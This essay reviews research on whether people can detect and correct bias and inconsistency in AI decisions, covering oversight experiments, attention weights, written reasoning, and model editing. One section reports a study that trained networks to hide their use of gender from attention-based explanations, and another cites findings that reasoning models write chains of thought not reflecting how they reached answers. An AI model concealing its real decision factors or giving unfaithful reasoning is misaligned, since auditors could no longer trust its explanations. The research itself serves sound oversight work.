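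People who saw the explanations also had slightly higher accuracy scores, by 4 points with gender and 2 with the university. But the researchers had built the data so that women repaid on time less often, and their estimate of the right answers kept that pattern, so following the bias raised people's scores. If a moral task were scored against past human verdicts, following a prejudice in those verdicts would also raise people's scores.

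After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model's acceptance rate for women had been about 65% of its rate for men, and that a common legal guideline requires at least 80%. They also told some people in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. Those who got both pieces of information and could see the model's workings became more aware of the bias and accepted 10 percentage points more women in the second round. Those who got the same information but couldn't see the model's workings also became more aware of the bias, but the balance of their decisions didn't change significantly.

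The improvement with explanations and a warning mostly reversed the harm from the first round. People who had both made decisions no more equal than those of people who had started with neither. Everyone heard about the bias before the second round, so practice may also account for some of the improvement. Some participants remained unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

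One participant found an inconsistency by comparing cases. This person overruled a prediction that a woman would pay late after seeing that the model had predicted that a man with the same occupation would pay on time. The participant needed only the model's outputs and a memory of the earlier applicant to make this comparison.

Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues describe one by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected features, such as gender, lowered perceived fairness. When perceived fairness was lower, participants overruled the AI more often, including when this made the outcome less fair. Goyal and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that explanations led to more unfair decisions, even after participants no longer had access to the model. In both experiments, measuring only perceived fairness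 would not have revealed that decisions were getting worse.

### Overseers who know about the bias

Professionals might do better than online workers. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems partly to protect fundamental rights. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested such oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

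First, 528 members of the public did a task. For the hiring experiment, the task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the lending experiment, it was to decide how much of a borrowed sum to return. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that didn't. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

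Participants did not have to discover this bias themselves, because the researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers also showed how important each characteristic was to the AI and marked each applicant's characteristics with plus or minus signs. In the sample display, the man has two pluses for gender and the woman has two minuses.

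The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reports that they followed each AI's advice 55% of the time. That is only slightly more often than a coin toss would agree with the AI, if it favoured one applicant in every pair. Biased advice can still tilt the results against women when people don't follow it blindly, and the professionals were no more likely to resist it when they knew it was biased.

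Every group that received AI advice also saw the marks, so the experiment did not test transparency. It does suggest that showing people a bias and warning them of it may not be enough to make them correct it, even when a model is readable. The payment may have discouraged them from correcting it, because an applicant's gender could help predict performance. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI. So they may have noticed the discrimination and decided to accept it.

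The fair AI, a model with gender and nationality removed, reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. Before the task, German professionals had tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian professionals had tended to prefer Italians. The researchers found that people overruled the fair AI to suit such preferences.

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington made it easier to compare applicants. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally well qualified, and details such as their names signalled their race. Participants saw the qualified candidates together, so they could in principle have noticed that credentials didn't justify a preference for one race. Yet, according to the headline, their choices reflected the bias in the AI's suggestions.

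Reviewers might do better if they could see patterns across many decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its own experiment, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. Outcome data can reveal an unequal acceptance rate whether or not anyone can read the model, but it wouldn't reveal contradictions that cancel out, like those in the kidney tree.

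### Moral advice and who seems to have written it

The experiments so far concern decisions about people, while the evidence on moral verdicts is mainly about agreement. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Some scenarios had no moral content. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or personal ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five. Each answer contained a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification.

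Another 230 people each read about 45 of these answers. For each, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one version of GPT-3.5 and 71% for the other.

People agreed more with AI-written answers than with human ones in personal dilemmas, but preferred the human answers in scenarios without moral content. In every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written. This effect, which the researchers call an anti-AI bias, persisted when they had GPT-3.5 shorten its answers and add a few typing errors to make them look more human.

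Readers guessed whether a human or a machine wrote the answer, so disliking an answer may have led them to believe a machine wrote it, rather than the reverse. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people might attribute an answer they like to a human to avoid the discomfort of agreeing with a machine. An experiment that labelled the same answer "human" for some readers and "AI" for others would distinguish between these explanations.

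Agreement is also weak evidence that people checked the reasons. One of GPT-3.5's answers compares policy A, which has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, with policy B, which has an 8% chance of causing 10,000. It recommends A because A "has a lower chance of causing deaths", which is false. The recommendation is still defensible, because the expected number of deaths is $0.10 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ under A and $0.08 \times 10{,}000 = 800$ under B. A reader who agrees with both the verdict and the justification may have missed the mistake, but this experiment can't distinguish that reader from one who agrees with sound reasoning.

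Every answer came with a justification, so the results can't show whether justifications make people more or less critical. GPT-3.5's answers favoured sacrificing one person for several far more in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. This may or may not be inconsistent, since philosophers disagree about whether pushing someone is worse than diverting a boxcar towards them. Garcia and colleagues found the shift by comparing answers across scenarios, but their readers rated each answer separately and were not asked to make that comparison.

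## Do attention weights or written reasoning show why a moral judgement came out as it did?

Unlike decision trees and weighted sums, language models can judge a dilemma that someone describes in their own words. A person can inspect the model's attention weights and the reasons it writes with its answer. Either would help with diagnosis if it identified what produced the verdict.

### How a small weight can decide a verdict

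Suppose a small network decides whether someone deserves blame from the words "she broke promise". Attention gives each word a score $s$, here 0 for "she", 1 for "broke" and 2 for "promise", and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3}}.$$

The network multiplies each word's weight by its value and adds the results. In a real network a value is a long list of numbers, but here it is a single number for how strongly the word counts towards blame. The verdict is blame if the total reaches 1.

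| Word | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| promise | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| broke | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.09 | 9.0 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.11 |

If "he" replaces "she" and gets the same weight but has a value of 2, it contributes only 0.18. The total falls to 0.48, and the man is not blamed. Someone who saw only the weights would think that the promise mattered most, although changing the person's gender changed the verdict.

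A second problem is that most networks pass information between words before they apply attention, so the numbers representing "broke" may already reflect the "she" next to it. Even a weight of zero on "she" would not prove that the network ignored gender. Large language models repeat the process over many layers, each with several components, called attention heads, that calculate their own weights. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that the weights grow more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular words.

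### The dispute over attention

Researchers used to treat attention weights as explanations fairly freely. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this with two kinds of test, mostly on networks that classify text. The first compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. These measures often gave different results from attention.

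They then replaced the attention weights in trained networks, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible that left the prediction almost unchanged. Such weights were easy to find. They argued that if a network would give the same answer with its attention on quite different words, its actual weights can't be a faithful explanation of that answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's first test convincing but not their second, which changed the weights separately for each text after cutting them off from the parts of the network that compute them. Nobody had shown that a working network would produce those alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that people use attention as one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't make it false.

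They proposed four tests and ran them on film reviews, news articles and hospital records. The simplest gave every word the same weight. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, and they concluded that attention can't explain much in a network that doesn't need it. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without tampering.

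For the other two tests, they trained an imitator, a complete network that copied the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then gave each network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows how well the simpler network judged whether film reviews were positive, using F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

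| Where the simpler network's weights came from | F1 |
|---|---|
| The same weight for every word | 0.863 |
| Its own training | 0.888 |
| The original attention network | 0.905 |
| The imitator | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently picked out useful words, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that attention is meaningful. But the imitator should worry an auditor, because its F1 on the reviews was 0.905, as good as the original's, even though its weights pointed to unhelpful words. Reading the weights alone would not reveal this to someone who had only the imitator, who would need to run the test with the simpler network.

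Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention weights. They distinguish plausible explanations, which a person finds convincing, from faithful ones, which describe what produced the output. Someone looking for the cause of an inconsistent verdict needs a faithful explanation.

### A model trained to hide its use of gender

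*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that attention could mislead people, which neither side had shown before. The researchers used networks that read short biographies and classified each person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers made gender an even better clue by removing nine-tenths of the female surgeons and nine-tenths of the male physicians who were not surgeons.

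They then trained some networks to keep their attention off words such as "she" and "Mr". If $a$ is the share of attention on these words, training added a penalty of

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With $\lambda = 1$, putting half the attention on gender words costs 0.69 and putting 1% there costs 0.01. The penalty applies only to the attention weights, so the network remains free to use gender in any way that doesn't show up in them.

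| Version of the network | Accuracy | Attention on gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender words removed from the text | 93.3% | None |
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Trained with the penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 96.4% | 0.08% |

With the penalty, attention on gender words almost disappeared, but accuracy didn't fall as low as that of the network that never saw those words. The penalised network must therefore still have been using gender.

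Pruthi and colleagues showed how with a second task, in which networks had to identify the gender of the person in a biography. The data contained only biographies whose pronouns gave the answer. After training the networks with the penalty, the researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. A network that passes information between words was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had already passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words. A simpler network that could not do this fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. It had been relying on a tiny weight multiplied by a very large value, like the one for "she" in the invented example.

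The researchers also showed predictions to three graduate students who didn't know about the project, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. Each student saw 50 biographies per version and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the penalised network's. They trusted the penalised network's highlighting almost as much as the ordinary network's, rating it 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. They didn't suspect gender in a third network either, which was trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, but they rated its highlighting only 1.00 because it usually fell on a single uninformative word.

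Three students are a very small sample, though they agreed with one another almost perfectly. The deception was also deliberate, so the study can't show how often ordinary training hides a bias. It does show that an auditor can't rule out bias by reading attention weights that the developer controlled. Deciding who is a surgeon isn't a moral judgement, but a network that assigns blame could hide its use of gender in the same way. Changing "Ms" to "Mr" in a few hundred biographies would probably have exposed the penalised network's bias without anyone looking at its attention weights.

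### Attention as a lead to follow up

The argument about attention has continued, though some researchers have lost interest in it. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions Bastings and Filippova, who asked why people worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already exist for measuring the importance of words.

Some researchers still defend attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a network that predicts which laws apply to a case, and treats the network's attention to each sentence as a partial explanation of the prediction. The researchers check this by deleting the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the prediction changes. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it tests whether the prediction depended on those sentences.

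Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a certain word and measured its attention at the moment it obeyed or failed. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from these averages. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which shows where information can flow but not what the model does with it.

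In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still called the question contested and noted that most early studies tested networks that classify text rather than write it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes pictures of attention as post hoc explanations. It says these can suggest hypotheses, but finding the mechanism requires changing part of the model and watching the effect. That seems right, and it fits how people still use attention to debug models. For example, a heavy weight on "girlfriend" when a model judges a quarrel would be a reason to test whether gender affects the verdict, though a light weight wouldn't justify skipping the test.

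### A small attention model for moral dilemmas

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a small model for moral decisions to avoid the difficulties of large ones. They trained it on answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

Their model receives 23 entries for each of the two groups instead of text. Most entries are types of character, such as "criminal" or "pregnant". The model represents each entry with 64 numbers: 32 for the type, 16 for how many there are and 16 for which group they belong to. The network has two layers with two attention heads each, and 104,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On 1.7 million scenarios held out from training, it matched people's choices 77.1% of the time. How good that score is depends on how well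 simpler models predict the same choices. A version with three layers and twice as many heads reached 77.5%, but the researchers kept the smaller one because it was easier to study.

The model's inputs all have plain meanings, but it fails Lipton's test of simulatability. Looking at each parameter for one second would take a person 29 hours, even without doing any of the calculations. Goel and colleagues therefore studied the model with analytical tools, much as other researchers study large models.

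They also found that the raw model contradicted itself. Its answer could depend on which group came first, although the order has no moral relevance. To remove this, they run every dilemma in both orders and average the results. Let $g(A,B)$ be the probability that the raw model gives to choosing the second group when A comes first and B second. The final probability of choosing B is

$$P(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g(A,B) + \bigl(1 - g(B,A)\bigr)\right].$$

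Suppose the raw model gives B a probability of 0.70 when B is second and 0.40 when A is second, so it chooses whichever group comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives B a probability of $(0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55$ and A a probability of $(0.30 + 0.60)/2 = 0.45$. These add up to 1 and are the same in both orders, so the model now chooses B whichever group comes first.

This repair is guaranteed to work, but it doesn't depend on transparency, since it would work equally well on a black box that returns probabilities. It also leaves the cause of the contradiction in the model. The researchers don't report how often swapping the groups changed the raw model's choice, so it's unclear how serious the problem was. Averaging also doesn't fix other inconsistencies, such as treating a man and a woman differently.

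### Looking for biases inside it

Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas to find out whom the model favours. They estimated how much each type of character changed the probability that the model would choose a group, allowing for the size of both groups. A pregnant woman raised that probability by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. These are the paper's clearest findings about the model's values, and the researchers obtained them using only the model's inputs and outputs.

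They then looked for where the biases arise. For each attention head they calculated

$$I = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) \times |\mathrm{Corr}(\alpha, b)|,$$

where $\alpha$ stands for the head's attention weights and $b$ for how strongly the model prefers the favoured group. A head scores highly if its weights vary a lot between cases and rise or fall with the bias. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, mainly in one head, and the preference for humans over animals mainly in the second. Biases about age and social role were spread over both layers.

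This method has the weakness that the dispute over attention exposed. A head's weights can correlate with a bias without causing it, and a head with small, steady weights can still contribute to a bias if its value vectors are large. A more direct test would have been to switch off the head associated with criminals and check whether criminals then fared better.

The researchers did try a causal test on a different part of the model. They estimated a weight for each type of character from the model's choices, setting a man's weight to 1, and added up the weights to predict which group the model would favour in each scenario. These predictions matched the model's choices in 92.1% of cases. They then searched one block of the second layer for the neurons responsible and disabled 45 of the block's 256 neurons.

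Disabling the 45 selected neurons reduced agreement by only 1.2 percentage points, from 92.1% to 90.8% (the figures are rounded). Always picking the more common answer would give 77.7% agreement, so the full network's margin over that baseline is $92.1 - 77.7 = 14.4$ points, and disabling the neurons removed about $1.2/14.4 = 8.3\%$ of it. Disabling the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected ones contribute something. But over nine-tenths of the margin remained without them, so either the search missed most of what produces the model's choices or other parts of the network can take over.

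The 92.1% may be more useful to an auditor than the neurons. It means that a short list of weights, one for each type of character, reproduces most of the network's choices, and anyone can see from such a list that a criminal counts for less than a man. (It measures agreement with the network, not with the people who took part in the Moral Machine.)

Explanations of single cases were harder to interpret. When the model chose between three men and three criminals, a method that combines attention weights with their effect on the output gave "criminal" a relevance of 0.27, far more than anything else. The method also gave 0.03 each to male and female doctors, which would probably puzzle a reader because there were no doctors in the case. The model has an entry for doctors even when their number is zero, so their absence might have influenced the choice.

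Goel and colleagues tested no human readers, so their study can't show whether any of these displays would help a person find a contradiction. They suggest that developers could remove the bias against criminals if they knew where it was in the model, for example by fixing the attention weights of that head, but they did not try this. The study shows that a small attention model can learn moral choices reasonably well, but it provides much less evidence about whether people can understand how the model does so.

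### Reasons given before and after the answer

Written reasoning is easier to read than attention weights. Many language models write out steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and nearly all will explain an answer afterwards if asked. But the model generates this text too, so readers can't assume that the stated reasons influenced the verdict.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the reasoning models wrote before a decision with the reasoning they wrote after one. They gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties, such as treating everyone equally. They scored the balance of reasons from −1 (only duties) to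 1 (only consequences).

| | Reasoning first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all cases | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Balance of reasons, cases about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Balance of reasons, cases about age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Chose the larger group when sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

Explanations written after the decision appealed more to consequences than chains of thought did, in every category. According to the abstract, chains of thought tend to favour duties, but their average of 0.05 is slightly on the consequences side of zero, so "evenly balanced" is more accurate. The difference between the two conditions is clearer than any preference for duties or consequences within either one.

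The decisions changed as well. Models that reasoned first saved the larger group much more often, although they talked less about consequences. These findings are compatible because models that stressed equality, which Samway and colleagues count as a duty, also tended to save more people. Valuing every life equally is a reason to save five people rather than one.

So the difference in reasons doesn't prove that the later explanations are false. A model that has just saved one doctor instead of five criminals has a different decision to explain, and the doctor's future usefulness is an obvious reason to give. Samway and colleagues suggest instead that a model that decides first relies on associations with types of people and then constructs a justification. In support, they found that how often models saved the larger group was more closely related to the reasons given before deciding than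 to those given afterwards. They infer that chains of thought are probably more faithful than later explanations, but say they can't establish causality.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking a model for its explanation before its verdict changed more than a fifth of verdicts. This matters for checking consistency because asking for reasons can change the judgement they are supposed to explain.

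### Reasons that match and reasons that matter

A more obvious failure is that a justification can fail to fit the choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Language models scored the responses using Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to applying universal principles.

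Choices and justifications mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave a justification from Kohlberg's highest stages for a choice that fitted a lower one. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and consider it logically incoherent. That is debatable, since the stages describe reasons, and people can defend either choice in most of these dilemmas with reasons from any stage.

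They also found that 86% of model responses were at the two highest stages, compared with about 20% among people, and that the average stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next. The stages are a coarse measure, but if a model appeals to human dignity whatever it decides, that appeal won't help explain why it judged two similar cases differently.

Even a justification that fits a judgement perfectly may have played no part in producing it. Kasat and colleagues cite work by Chen and others, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason before answering, routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. Those models are now old, and the finding may not hold to the same degree for current ones.

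Researchers test faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard methods, which it credits to Lanham and colleagues:

- ask for the answer without any reasoning, and see whether it is the same;
- insert a mistake into the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes;
- reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether the answer stays the same;
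- replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, and see whether the answer survives.

These methods show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning mentions everything that mattered. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train language models to agree with themselves, describes a test that comes closer to what a moral auditor needs. The tester changes the factor in the case that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the new answer is the one that reasoning implied.

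Suppose a model blames a man for spending shared savings and writes that the decisive point was that he hid it from his partner. An auditor can test this by editing the story so that he told his partner beforehand. If the model still blames him just as much, the stated reason was not decisive. The auditor can also change something the reasoning never mentioned, such as the man's gender. If that reverses the verdict, the reasoning left out a cause, however sensible it sounded. Both checks compare answers to slightly different cases, so the auditor still has to test pairs of cases, and the written reasoning only helps in choosing which pairs to try.

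The most direct evidence about causes comes from changing the model's internal state. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with publicly available weights. They recorded each model's internal activity while it read scenarios about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, and subtracted the average activity for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the concern. When they added some of this direction to the activity as the model answered moral questions, its answers shifted as expected.

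This shows that the directions can influence moral outputs, which neither attention weights nor written reasoning can establish. But making a model's answer more loyal by steering it towards loyalty doesn't show that loyalty decided any particular verdict it reached without steering. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity and some programming skill, so for now it is a tool for researchers and well-equipped auditors. A reviewer approving a single verdict would still have only the model's written reasons to rely on.

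## Once an inconsistency is found, can people correct it?

Someone who finds that the kidney tree treats the 49-year-old and the 51-year-old differently can override one output or change the tree. Overriding is quicker but leaves the cause in place. Like the manager's reduction of one employee's penalty, it can also treat identical cases differently. Changing the tree gives patients with identical records the same answer, but it also affects people whose cases nobody has looked at.

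### Repairing the kidney tree

Suppose the hospital decides that heavy drinking should count at any age and adds the drinking question to the branch for patients aged 50 or over. Heavy drinkers in that group now get low priority. The others still get high priority if they have waited more than five years and not otherwise.

| Patient | Under 50 | 50 or over, before | 50 or over, after |
|---|---|---|---|
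| Heavy drinker, waited over five years | Low | High | Low |
| Heavy drinker, waited five years or less | Low | Low | Low |
| Not a heavy drinker, waited over five years | High | High | High |
| Not a heavy drinker, waited five years or less | High | Low | Low |

The 51-year-old drops to low priority, the same as the 49-year-old, who gains nothing. Every other older heavy drinker with a long wait drops too, including a 70-year-old who has waited nine years and whose priority nobody had questioned.

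The repair is also incomplete, because age still changes the verdict in the bottom row. If the four kinds of patient are equally common at every age, half of the younger patients get high priority but only a quarter of the older ones do. The original tree gave both groups high priority at the same rate. And if the hospital has promised high priority to everyone who has waited more than five years, two of the tree's endings now conflict with that promise instead of one.

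To make age irrelevant, the hospital has to choose one verdict for the top row and one for the bottom row. If it leaves the middle rows unchanged, there are four possible rules.

| Heavy drinker, long wait | Not a heavy drinker, short wait | Who gets high priority |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Anyone who doesn't drink heavily |
| High | Low | Anyone who has waited over five years |
| Low | Low | Only patients who meet both conditions |
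| High | High | Patients who meet either condition |

All four rules treat patients of different ages alike, and anyone can understand them. Only the two with "high" in the first column are consistent with the hospital's promise. The last rule gives high priority to three of the four kinds of patient, so the priority helps each of them less when kidneys are scarce. The hospital can read the tree, so it can see who would gain and lose under each rule before it makes a change.

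### Editing a curve by hand

The best-known example of people finding a fault by reading a model is a medical one, an additive model that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability, Then What?* that pneumonia patients with asthma probably received earlier and more intensive care. The pattern in the records may have been real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home.

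Wang's team, which includes Caruana, built a tool called GAM Changer that shows the curve for each feature and lets people flatten, smooth or drag part of it. Working with a physician, they removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. They also noticed that the predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, and raised that risk to the level for slightly younger patients.

The edit for patients over 100 reduced accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, equivalent to two patients. It affected only 28 people in the sample and produced a new error for one in 14 of them. Overall accuracy barely reflects this, so GAM Changer also reports accuracy for the affected group. The tool also showed that this group was disproportionately female.

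Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the asthma edit, and one would be hard to interpret. The records show how asthmatic patients fared with extra care, so a model that rates them low-risk may score better on those records and still be more dangerous. Likewise, removing a prejudice from a moral model could lower its agreement with the past verdicts it was trained on.

A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at certain high body temperatures for no medical reason, and the physician feared that children with those temperatures might miss treatment. Wang and colleagues write that a large hospital will use an adapted version of the edited model. These cases show that experts can edit a readable model, but not whether patients did better afterwards.

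Editing also requires agreement about what counts as a fault. Wang's team gave seven data scientists a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan, and they disagreed about whether one part of it was fair. They could all see from a curve that the model rated applicants with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another was uncomfortable making that change and wanted to ask finance experts first.

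One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit and lets users reverse it, but Wang and colleagues accept that these safeguards can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias. An auditor could at least see the new curve.

### Correcting a fact the model got wrong

Sometimes a model's rule is sound but it has misread the case. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed networks that let a person correct such a mistake. The first part of the network turns an input $x$ into a list of named concepts, and the second part uses only those concepts to reach an answer:

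$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

In the main example, the network takes an X-ray of a knee ($x$), estimates ten clinical signs such as bone spurs ($\hat{c}$), and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 ($\hat{y}$). If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the value for that sign, and the network recalculates the severity.

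Correcting two signs reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections by copying the true values from the dataset, without any radiologists using the network, so the result shows what a person could achieve if they always knew the right value. They say proving a benefit for real radiologists would take more careful human studies.

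Corrections don't always help. Koh and colleagues trained one network to put much more weight on getting the final answer right than on getting the concepts right. Replacing its concept values with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. The network's values no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and a person reading the list would have had no warning of this. In another test, they replaced the second part of the network with a weighted sum, which is easier to read. This made corrections less effective, and they couldn't explain why.

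Two further papers extend these results, again with simulated corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses leakage, in which concept values carry information that their names don't suggest. With less leakage, accuracy rose steadily as researchers corrected more groups of concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a trade-off between fixing wrong answers and preserving right ones when researchers strengthen the concepts present in an image, and mild corrections balanced the two best.

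In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the network describes an image in words before classifying it. Adding a single concept to the description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the kinds of image it most often got wrong. But the researchers chose each concept from the correct category, so they had to know the right answer before they could make the correction, and someone correcting a disputed moral judgement doesn't have that answer.

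Concept correction could still help with some moral inconsistencies. Suppose a language model reads patients' notes and fills in the features for the kidney tree, but is quicker to label women than men as heavy drinkers. A doctor who spots a wrong label can correct it, and the tree then applies the same rule to that woman as to anyone else. This repairs only that output, and the language model may still mislabel the next woman. Correcting features would not help with the 49-year-old and the 51-year-old, because their features are already right and their unequal treatment comes from the tree.

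### When the public adjusts a model

People other than doctors and data scientists might also want to correct a model. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) asked 388 online participants, recruited without regard to technical knowledge, to examine a logistic regression model that approved or rejected loans. Participants could see the weight of each of its 26 features. The model approved foreigners at 72% of the rate for citizens, below the 80% threshold in a common legal guideline. In the bank's own decisions, the figure was 85%, so training had made the disparity worse.

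Each participant had 20 minutes to explore 300 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag bars to suggest new weights. On average, they marked about 28 decisions as fair and seven as unfair. Many said afterwards that they couldn't find any systematic errors. Even so, their suggestions seem to have helped. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* that the earlier feedback increased fairness on one measure and for one feature.

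Nakao's team averaged the weights that participants had proposed for each application and used those averages only for that application. Applications without suggestions kept the original weights. In effect, this method combined many overrides rather than producing one corrected model. Two applicants with identical details could therefore get different scores if participants had proposed weights for only one of them. The acceptance rates for foreigners and citizens could move closer together while the treatment of individuals became less consistent.

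Taka and colleagues tried a different approach, which lets people correct a model without understanding all of it. Their model adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is much harder to read. In their first study, 58 people marked loan decisions as fair or unfair and adjusted weights, and the researchers retrained the model on this feedback. In a second study, 66 people could see how their feedback affected fairness as they worked.

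The researchers built one model from everyone's feedback and a personal model for each participant. With personal models, no one has to settle disagreements between participants, but they would be a poor basis for a bank's decisions, since an applicant's loan could depend on whose model the bank used.

### Learning a principle from agreed cases

People can also correct a readable model by giving examples from which a program works out the rule. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, learns from the judgements of ethicists in this way. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how GenEth identifies the ethically relevant features of a situation, such as possible harm to a patient, and derives a duty from each, such as minimising that harm. GenEth then learns a principle for choosing between two actions. It can explain a choice by showing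 how the actions compare on each feature and citing the principle.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) explains the learning procedure. A principle consists of lower bounds on how much better or worse one action must do than another on each duty to be preferable. The program starts with bounds so low that every case meets them. It then raises some of them until the principle excludes every case in which ethicists preferred the other action but still covers every case in which they preferred the first.

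In an invented example, a care robot must decide whether to tell a doctor that a patient has refused her medicine, or to wait. The numbers show how much better telling the doctor is than waiting on each duty.

| Case | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | Tell the doctor |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | Wait |

The program has to exclude case 2 and keep case 1. It could require at least +2 on preventing harm, or at least −1 on respecting autonomy. Both principles are readable and fit both cases. But for a new patient with +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, only the autonomy principle supports telling the doctor. So fitting every training case doesn't determine the right recommendation in new ones.

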